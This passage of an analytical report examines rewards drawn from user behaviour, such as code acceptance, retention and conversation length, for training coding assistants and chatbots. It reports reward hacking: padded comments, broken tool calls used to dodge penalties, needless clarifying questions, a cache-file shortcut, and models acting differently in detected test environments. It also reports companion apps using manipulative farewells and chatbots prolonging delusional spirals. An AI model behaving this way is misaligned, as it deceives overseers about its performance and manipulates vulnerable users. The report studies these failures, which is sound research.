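|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Copying and acceptance followed how helpful participants found their assistant, not how fast they worked. Participants with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks almost as quickly as those with GPT-3.5, but they accepted and copied the least and rated their assistant the least helpful. In the chat groups alone, people with the 34b model were 23% faster than people with the 7b model (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%) but copied slightly less.

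Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, so many of these differences could be chance. The gaps in copying are not statistically significant, and neither is the gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models. These results don't establish that people copy less from better assistants. A safer conclusion is that the measured times showed a difference in speed that the copy rates did not.

Factors other than the text itself may partly explain this. The 34b chat model took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others, and several participants complained about the wait. One wrote that relying on memory was sometimes faster. In the autocomplete group, over half of the comments mentioned suggestions that ignored the surrounding code.

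Acceptance can also mislead because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from the 7b model, which corrected the ranking based on acceptance and agreed with the time measurements.

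More recent work shows how much acceptance depends on the developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted and rejected suggestions differed in how often earlier suggestions had been accepted by the same developer and in the same project, but they didn't differ significantly in length or in similarity to the preceding code.

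A small neural network that received only background features of this kind, and nothing about the suggestion itself, predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. With so few developers, that accuracy may not carry over to new ones. Jiang and colleagues still argue that the most important factor is whether a suggestion matches what the developer intended, which nobody can observe when the suggestion appears. But a reward model trained on acceptance could score well by recognising developers who tend to accept suggestions, much as Meta's models scored well by recognising the kind of conversation.

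### Cursor Tab and the value of showing nothing

Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, directly on acceptance. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

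0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. If Cursor rewarded acceptances without penalising rejections, showing any suggestion with even a slight chance of acceptance would raise the average reward, and programmers would constantly see bad suggestions.

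The 25% threshold reflects a judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for the interruptions of three rejected ones. A company that wanted a different threshold t could set the reward to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t, where p is the probability of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to suggest more.

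To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how J changes with the model's weights:

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action (which can be to show nothing), π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. Each training step makes an action more probable if its reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. The estimate is unbiased only if the actions come from the version of the model Cursor is currently training, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

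The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming a similar number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose they used to accept 20 out of every 100. The new model would show 79, of which they would accept about 20 and reject 59, down from 80 rejections. That is a real benefit, since each bad suggestion is a distraction. But it comes mostly from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which isn't clear from the 28% rise in acceptance rate alone.

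GitHub has published similar figures for the next edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. The last column below is the product of the changes in the two rates, which assumes that the acceptance rate counts only suggestions shown.

| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

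November looks like the best release and April the worst by acceptance rate, but the order is reversed by number of accepted suggestions. Neither measure shows which release helped developers most. GitHub made the May model suggest code less often because some developers had complained of too many suggestions, but others wanted more. The rate at which developers hid suggestions fell with every release, by 17.5%, 20.0% and 25.6%, so all three seem to have been improvements in some way.

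Besides relying on user events, GitHub used a large language model during training to grade suggested edits against written criteria, including whether the change was easy to read on screen. It also held back nearly thirty candidate models between May and November because none was strong enough to replace the May model.

### Why counting characters encourages longer text

An acceptance rate counts a closing bracket the same as a working function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. In 2025 GitHub began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well, meaning text that programmers accept and don't later delete. Its new completion model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

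Counting characters creates the opposite temptation, as an invented example shows.

| Suggestion | Characters | Chance of acceptance | Expected accepted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket and line ending | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| A useful line of code | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| The same line with an 80-character comment | 120 | 25% | 30 |

A model trained on the acceptance rate would favour the bracket, and one trained on characters would favour the comment, so neither would favour the useful line by itself. Counting only retained characters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If programmers later delete half of the comment, the padded suggestion still yields 20 characters (0.25 × 80), more than the 14 from the plain one.

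A suggestion of n characters with acceptance probability p(n) yields n · p(n) accepted characters on average. Padding raises this average whenever length grows by a larger factor than acceptance falls. For example, doubling the length raises it if acceptance falls by less than half. Comments make good padding for code because they can't stop the program from running, and many programmers won't bother to delete them. In ordinary chatbots, polite openings and restated questions would work the same way.

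Early versions of GitHub's reinforcement learning over-optimized for longer completions and added too many comments, which the company calls reward hacking. It responded with guardrails that penalise unnecessary commentary. GitHub describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but doesn't say that retained characters were the reward in that training. The episode is evidence that a completion model can drift towards longer text under a reward meant to measure usefulness, but it doesn't show that counting retained characters caused the drift.

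Cursor saw a related drift without any users involved. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its coding agent began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments while training on simulated tasks. The company adds extra rewards for good behaviour as such problems appear, and it also subtracts a length penalty:

C(x) = [ (1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1 ] / [ k(1 − q) ]

where x combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and k and q control the shape of the curve. The cost of one more unit of x is (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. An unnecessary paragraph therefore costs more on a quick job than on a long one, where the agent may need hundreds of steps.

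A company could also measure the share of text that users keep, so that length no longer counts directly, but padding can raise the share too. Suppose a programmer keeps 24 of the 40 lines that an agent writes, or 60%. If the agent adds 40 lines of harmless comments and she keeps 36 of them, the share rises to 75%, although she has no more working code.

### What it means when code survives

Cursor judges its agent partly by its Keep Rate, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A low rate probably means users had to correct the work by hand or ask the agent to try again. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in the error report from a crash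 was not.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits, and users decided not to commit most of the rest. Users committed 65% of the agent's code when it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the study calls vibe coding, and 56% when they and the agent shared the writing.

Vibe-coded code survived more often but was less secure, so survival alone doesn't measure quality. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in shared ones and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher survival may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny is the more worrying possibility, given the vulnerabilities. But the comparison doesn't prove that less scrutiny caused them, because these developers chose to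 publish their sessions and may have picked vibe coding for different kinds of work.

Code also disappears for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 open-source projects after developers had merged them (accepted them into the shared code). About a quarter of the changes repaired a defect, and the proportion was similar for agents' and people's code. The rest adapted the code to new needs, tidied it or guarded against future problems. Bad code also survives indefinitely if the project is abandoned.

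Early changes to merged code can be planned. When Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, modified its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original task or were the next step in a series of similar changes. A company that measured whether code survived for a week would count this work in progress as failure.

Rahman and colleagues also compared agents' code with people's code under 88 combinations of measurement choices to test how much the answer depends on the method. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction, and the agents' code tended to last longer. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people changed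 or replaced Devin's code sooner than human code. When the calculation allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, no more than would be expected by chance.

In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines, and a keyword classifier counted it as a repair because its message began with "fix". If each line is counted separately, one person's formatting preference becomes 128 signs of bad code. An A/B test protects a company from part of this problem because both groups contain a similar mix of projects, but the company still has to count users or projects, not lines, when it calculates how certain the result is. The reward has no such protection, since a training step can't distinguish a restyled line from one that failed.

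### Whether real users make hacking harder

Cursor's training of its coding agent, Composer, is the fullest published example of training on whether users keep text. Each five-hour round starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from customers' sessions. The short cycle keeps the data close to what the policy gradient requires, which is data generated by the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be harder and more likely to optimize a behaviour past the point where it helps. The automated tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's own engineers.

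Latency also fell, by 10.3%, in the A/B test where users kept more of Composer's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for any of these changes. Faster answers may explain some of the fall in dissatisfaction, given how much participants in the RealHumanEval study disliked waiting.

Both of Composer's hacks, the broken tool commands and the clarifying questions, let it avoid a penalty. In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example with a broken command has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, so on a task that Composer would probably fail, a broken command was better than the expected penalty for trying.

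The clarifying questions were harder to deal with, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Tab gets zero reward for showing nothing, which teaches it useful restraint, but giving Composer zero reward for asking a question can make it too cautious. Suppose Composer gets +1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for one the user reverts, and 0 for a question. An edit with a chance p of being kept then has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so Composer maximizes its reward by asking whenever p is below 50%, even if the user would gladly have let it try. The tenth question also gets the same reward as the first. A penalty of 0.3 for each question would lower the threshold to 35%. Cursor's real reward had some flaw of this sort, but Jackson and colleagues haven't published the corrected version.

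Jackson and colleagues concede that training on real use makes reward hacking a greater risk, but they expect customers to expose it. They are partly right, because some hacks only work in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models sometimes behave differently when they can detect a fake environment, and try tricks to get a better reward. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking while training a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of artificial tasks. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and rewarded the agent for rebuilding it. The agent once recovered a deleted function's signature, the line that defines its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file. That trick wouldn't work on a customer's request for a new feature, because there would be no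 deleted code to recover.

The rest of the argument is weaker. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's staff discovered the clarifying questions through monitoring, not complaints. They also found the stray reasoning in Composer 2's comments through monitoring, during simulated training that involved no customers. Customers would have struggled to recognise the questions as a hack, since any single question can look like diligence. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which they take as a sign that agents seek too little guidance.

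Jackson and colleagues say that increasing the reward leads to a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but this condition fails in a hack, where the reward no longer matches what users want.

In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their prompts. But they objected about equally often in vibe coding and in shared work, even though vibe coding introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities per line, so they were evidently responding to something other than security. Cursor's claim is plausible for failures that customers will report, such as a crash or a missing button. But code with a vulnerability can stay in place for months and count as a kept edit the whole time.

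Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think user feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make it easier to learn whether a feature works. But users may also read less of the code, so whether they keep it would be a worse guide to anything they can't see by running the program.

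## Conversation length as a sign of interest

People who talk to a chatbot for company or amusement come for the conversation itself and rarely have text to copy or code to keep. Conversation length is therefore a more plausible measure of benefit for them than for other users. They can leave at any time without losing anything, so each new message is a decision to stay.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion called Day for about a month. The study required eight five-minute sessions. Participants averaged 8.8 sessions, hardly more than the minimum, but they talked for about 23 minutes at a time, or 3.4 hours in total, whereas bored people would have left after five minutes. Chai's results also link conversation length to interest, since the reward model that predicted continuation both lengthened conversations and brought more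 users back.

But Day's persistence may explain some of those minutes. The researchers had instructed it, in one of its two modes, to stay on a subject even when the participant tried to change it, and some participants felt pushed. Yun and colleagues also cite earlier research that found longer conversations aren't necessarily better or more satisfying.

### When a good answer ends the session

When the user wants something done, a longer conversation can be a sign of poor help rather than interest. If the tenant's first draft had been complete, she would have sent one message instead of six and been better off.

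Suppose that after each answer a user leaves satisfied with probability q, gives up with probability g, and otherwise sends another message. The average conversation then has 1 / (q + g) answers, and the share of users who leave satisfied is q / (q + g). The numbers below are invented.

| Chatbot | Leaves satisfied after an answer (q) | Gives up after an answer (g) | Average length | Users who leave satisfied |
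|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 2.0 messages | 80% |
| Gives better answers | 70% | 5% | 1.3 messages | 93% |
| Gives partial answers | 20% | 5% | 4.0 messages | 80% |
| Drives users away | 40% | 40% | 1.25 messages | 50% |

A company that rewarded long conversations would choose the chatbot that gives partial answers, even though it solves no more problems than the original and takes twice as long. Rewarding short conversations would be no better, because the company would then choose the chatbot that half of its users abandon.

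When people chat for its own sake, they mostly leave because they have lost interest or have something else to do, so a lower chance of leaving is usually a good sign. But general-purpose chatbots host both casual and task-based conversations, sometimes in one session. Average conversation length can therefore rise because users enjoy the chatbot's jokes more, or because the letters it drafts have got worse and need more revisions. The company would have to sort conversations by purpose before it could interpret the average.

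### The BlenderBot experiment

Even in purely social chat, rewarding a chatbot for getting replies can make its conversation worse. Pang and colleagues tested this on messages that BlenderBot exchanged with the public between August 2022 and January 2023. BlenderBot had about three billion parameters and was much weaker than current chatbots, but the experiment is still useful because it applied several signals to the same chatbot and the same log.

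For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier on the log to predict how the user would respond, such as whether they would reply at all, reply with at least 20 words, or reply joyfully with at least five words. The classifier then chose among 20 drafts. As a control, the researchers also picked drafts by the probability BlenderBot gave them. Accuracy in predicting the number of messages still to come never reached 60%, so they used the "any reply" label as a proxy for conversation length.

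Five crowdworkers compared each chosen answer with BlenderBot's ordinary answer and decided which was more sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 labelled the answers' behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen answers won minus the percentage they lost.

| How the answer was chosen | Lead in preference (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
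|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3 | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| Any reply | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5 | 56% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Non-negative reply of 5 words or more | +8.5 | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
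| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding long user replies improved the answers, according to crowdworkers, while rewarding any reply did not. Rewarding long replies gave the largest lead, with 43% of comparisons won and 31% lost. Rewarding joyful replies also gave a clear lead and halved the share of controversial answers. Only these two leads were statistically significant at the 5% level.

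The behaviour figures come from 200 answers per signal, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% amounts to 15 answers. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, that rise is about 1.9 standard errors, and the rise in unfriendly answers is about 1.1. The fall in controversial answers under the joy signal is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors. The control makes the provocation effect more believable. Picking among 20 drafts by probability left both behaviours slightly below their usual level, so choosing among drafts doesn't by itself make a chatbot provocative.

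The preference results are also a little less reliable than they look. The researchers collected 100 comparisons per signal, then another 100 only for signals with a large enough lead. The totals include the first 100, in which some of those leads may have been partly luck, so the winning margins are probably somewhat too wide. The result for "any reply" is based on only the first 100 comparisons, so a real gain or loss of several points could have gone undetected.

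### Why provocation works, and why questions multiply

Provocation can raise the reply rate. After a pleasant exchange, a user may have nothing to add and leave. If the chatbot has just insulted him or defended something he finds outrageous, he has a reason to write back, if only to object. The label doesn't depend on what the reply says, so his objection scores 1, just as a delighted question would. Under the joy label it scores 0, so the chatbot gains nothing by starting a quarrel. Pang and colleagues offer provocation only as a possible explanation and didn't test it separately.

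The "any reply" label may also have distinguished too little between answers. Its classifier already gave BlenderBot's ordinary answers an average score of 0.957, and selection raised this to 0.999. If nearly every tolerable answer gets a reply, selection favors whatever gets the few remaining users to respond, which may have little to do with quality. Scores for long replies rose from 0.332 to 0.708, so that classifier had more room to separate dull answers from interesting ones.

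Still, long replies aren't a safe signal, because a long message can be a tirade. The long-reply label produced as many unfriendly answers as the "any reply" label did. When the researchers removed new answers that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead for long replies grew from 12 points to about 16. Part of that gain is automatic, because they filtered only the new answers. They also caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice.

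A chatbot can get a reply more politely by asking a question. BlenderBot's ordinary answers sought information 32.5% of the time, and choosing answers by any of the signals raised that figure. Part of the rise was unrelated to users' behaviour, since choosing by probability alone raised it to 43%. But the share of answers that sought off-topic information rose from 3% to 8% under three of the signals, including joy. Pang and colleagues suspect that slightly irrelevant questions help keep people talking.

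The crowdworkers didn't seem to mind the questions, and a good question is part of good conversation. But they judged one answer at a time, and a question that seems friendly once can become tiresome at the end of every answer. Answers chosen for getting any reply were only about 3% longer than the originals. The largest increase, about 23%, came from rewarding replies of five words or more.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

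Conversation length is easier to interpret when a user says goodbye, because the goodbye separates the part of the conversation the user wanted from whatever comes after. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a companion designed for well-being. In very long conversations, the share exceeded half. So the most absorbed users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to keep them talking.

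The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app, and two coders checked them for emotional manipulation. The coders found it in 59% of responses on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on Flourish.

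About a third of the manipulative responses were complaints that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss by leaving (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few ignored the goodbye.

The 37% depends on a broad definition of manipulation that includes "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning to manipulate anyone. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been clingy or possessive by design. Still, these responses came after only four exchanges with a new user, so they can't have depended on a long relationship.

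De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether the tactics work. After they excluded a few people who failed a comprehension check, 1,161 participants each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and got one of six responses at random, five of them copied from the audited apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't announce this beforehand, so nobody had a financial reason to stay.

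| Response to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Extra words | Effect on messages (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 | – |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17.4 | 1.31 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 | 0.61 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 | 0.67 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 | 0.53 |
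| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 | 0.43 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference from the polite farewell divided by the typical spread between participants. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All five tactics prolonged the conversation, and the hint, a cliffhanger given as the user leaves, had by far the largest effect. The paper's summary reports up to a fourteenfold increase in messages, which is accurate enough but sounds larger than it is, because people who got a polite farewell wrote almost nothing. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

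In a sample of 250 continued conversations, 50 for each tactic, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were being polite, and some reassured the chatbot. All the sampled users who got the cliffhanger showed curiosity and 4% reacted negatively, while a third of those who got the restraint objected to it.

### How a cliffhanger holds people without pleasing them

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, guilty and angry they had felt on reading Jessie's response, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a response changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the cliffhanger's effect on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but none of the extra time, which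 is consistent with a short burst of protest. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not account for any of the effects.

Only the responses were randomly assigned, not the feelings, so the second half of this analysis is correlational. A follow-up with 1,160 people, chosen to represent the US population, compared only the cliffhanger with a polite farewell and gave clear evidence on the first half, the effect of responses on feelings. After a 15-minute chat, the cliffhanger raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The pattern was nearly the same after a five-minute chat. The cliffhanger kept people chatting equally well in both cases, so it doesn't need a long chat beforehand to work.

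When a chatbot ends a message on a cliffhanger, the user learns that there is something she doesn't know, and she can find out only by writing back. She may want to find out even if she doesn't expect to like the answer. A polite farewell gives her no such reason to reply, however much she enjoyed the conversation.

The experiment made people more curious but didn't change their expected enjoyment, even though curiosity and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.74 across individuals. An analyst with only a log and a questionnaire would find that curious users stay longer and enjoy themselves more, and might conclude from this that a chatbot should make people more curious.

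The questions covered whether continuing seemed likely to be fun at the moment Jessie answered the goodbye, not whether it turned out to be. A user might follow a hint without expecting much and still enjoy the next ten minutes. The study shows that people stayed without expecting more enjoyment, so length isn't a reliable sign of interest, but this doesn't prove that the extra time was worthless.

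Complaints are unlikely to expose the tactic. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the physical restraint and 70 after the plea, but only 43 after the cliffhanger. Readers recognised the cliffhanger as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but were no more likely to say they would leave. These ratings are stated intentions about an imaginary app. The section on return visits covers what users do over the following weeks.

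The reply-length signal from the BlenderBot experiment might have worked better here. People who replied to the cliffhanger wrote about five words per message ("Sure what is it?"), compared with about ten after the other tactics. A label that required a reply of at least 20 words would usually have given the cliffhanger a 0, although a chatbot could game it by asking for a longer answer.

### Long conversations in delusional spirals

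Some very long conversations come from people the chatbot is harming. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users whose logs showed delusional thinking, such as believing they had worked out how to travel faster than light. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, and a measure based only on conversation length would have rated several of these users as exceptionally satisfied.

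The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 features, then tested which features predicted how many more messages would follow. The doubling in remaining messages after romantic messages, mentioned earlier, occurred whether the user or the chatbot sent them. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or attached grand significance to the user's ideas.

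This analysis can't show that declarations of love keep people talking. It controls for a message's relative position in the conversation, which the wording suggests is the fraction of the conversation already over. If so, comparing how many messages follow two messages at the same position amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 to come, and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. The finding would then be that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. This could happen because romance prolongs a conversation, because long conversations turn romantic, or because lonely people talk longer and send more romantic messages.

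Users also started some of the romantic exchanges. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. These users might have stayed for hours however the chatbot replied.

The sample is also highly selected. The 19 cases came from a support organisation, referrals by journalists and a survey that asked about harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often long or romantic conversations go badly, but 19 cases are plenty to show that extremely long conversations can coincide with serious harm.

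*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, argues that product incentives are why assistants keep a conversation going when an agitated user needs it to end. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether those incentives shaped the models.

### What training has caused and what products only show

The evidence that rewarding a chatbot for drawing replies changes its behaviour comes from the BlenderBot experiment. The researchers controlled the signal, so any differences between the answers came from the signal or from chance. But they worked offline and no user received the selected answers, so nobody knows whether the controversial ones would have drawn more replies. In Chai's live tests, Irvine and colleagues measured how users responded but didn't report whether the answers became more provocative or clingy.

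Both experiments used best-of-N selection. Pang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning might need safeguards against reward gaming because their classifiers were imperfect.

The farewell experiment shows how a cliffhanger affects users, but Jessie used one because the researchers had scripted it, not because she had learned it from a reward. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour in the audited apps came from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai, which in 2023 described selecting for continuation, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users. Talkie, whose owner MiniMax says it trains on how long people stay, had one of the highest. The two apps differ in many other ways, and the audit didn't examine how either company trained its models, so comparing them can't show whether optimization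 caused the behaviour.

There is still good reason to expect training on length to produce clingy farewells. With K = 1, Chai's continuation label gives a 0 to the last answer in every conversation. A polite farewell is nearly always the last answer, so it nearly always gets a 0, while an answer that says "before you go" gets a 1 whenever the user replies. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to give polite farewells low scores, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

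A company could test this by training two copies of a chatbot on the same log, one with the chatbot's replies to goodbyes and one without, and comparing how each responds when a user tries to leave. Leaving those replies out would be a simple precaution whatever the test showed. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes reliably with a list of 60 common expressions, though a list can't detect users who leave without saying goodbye. The log would also still contain teaser endings on ordinary answers, which are the subject of the next section.

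Companies can also reward a chatbot when a conversation ends. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a study of a robot that talks to the public, includes "conversation closure" among the rewards it compares. In a well-being product, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) weights signs of therapeutic progress alongside signs of a relationship, so that training doesn't reward retention alone. Its researchers would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. The same safeguard matters for closure rewards, because a chatbot can end a conversation by being curt with someone who still needs help.

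## Follow-up messages and deliberately incomplete answers

Conversation length describes a whole session, while the follow-up rate is based on whether the user writes again after each answer. A company can therefore link each follow-up to the answer before it. Unlike a retry or a copy, which is only a click, a follow-up also has text the company can read, and that text often explains why the user sent it.

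We can learn little from the number of follow-up messages alone, because people send them for very different reasons. Suppose a user asks for a chicken stew recipe and how long the stew will keep.

| Kind of follow-up | Example | What it suggests about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | "I said chicken, not beef" | It was wrong |
| Clarification | "How long is 'until tender'?" | It was unclear or left something out |
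| Natural next step | "What goes well with it?" | It was good enough to build on |
| Thanks | "Great, thank you" | It probably helped |
| Provoked curiosity | "Sure, what's the trick?" | It hinted at something and held it back |

Some messages fit more than one row. "Can I freeze it?" looks like a next step, but this user had asked how long the stew would keep, so a better answer might have covered freezing. People also write again to answer the chatbot's questions. Asking how many people are coming to dinner can improve the recipe, or it can be a way to avoid committing to an answer, as Composer's clarifying questions were.

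### How many follow-ups are complaints

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat contains conversations that users shared in return for free access to GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare models.

The researchers put every user message after the first into one of six categories. Four are negative: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to correct it, and asking for information that the answer left out. The other two are praise and no feedback, which includes natural next steps. There is no separate category for curiosity provoked by the answer, though "Sure, what's the trick?" arguably asks for something the answer left out.

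They labelled just over 100 conversations by hand. The table gives the share of messages that they counted as feedback of any kind.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was common in later messages and praise was rare. If these counts are right, users are more likely to be trying to fix something as a conversation gets longer.

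But the counts probably overstate how often people complain. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out messages containing feedback, so each conversation was likely to include some. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but there were only 34, and nearly half of the messages came from late in the longer ones, where a few persistent users could have made most of the complaints.

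The paper's own figures also conflict. In the table above, 8% of WildChat follow-ups contain no feedback. But in an appendix, Liu and colleagues test a classifier on the same hand-labelled conversations and report averages that are possible only if about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback. That would be close to the result of Peng and colleagues, who found no explicit feedback in 82% of WildChat follow-ups.

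Different definitions could explain part of such a gap. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of implicit feedback, because it implies that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. Someone else might call it a natural next step. A company that trains on follow-ups has to classify thousands of such messages, and if it treats them as signs of dissatisfaction, it can end up scoring an ordinary conversation as a series of failures.

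Even trained readers don't always agree on these labels. When two of the researchers sorted the same conversations into the six categories, their Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, which did the labelling on a larger scale, chose the right category 49% of the time when labelling whole conversations.

### Training on what users complained about

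A complaint can provide more than a negative reward, because it often specifies what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about, giving it either the original request alone or the request, the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, on 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other.

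For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. They also tried KTO, which uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative, making praised answers more probable and criticised ones less so. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. These are the results for WildChat data.

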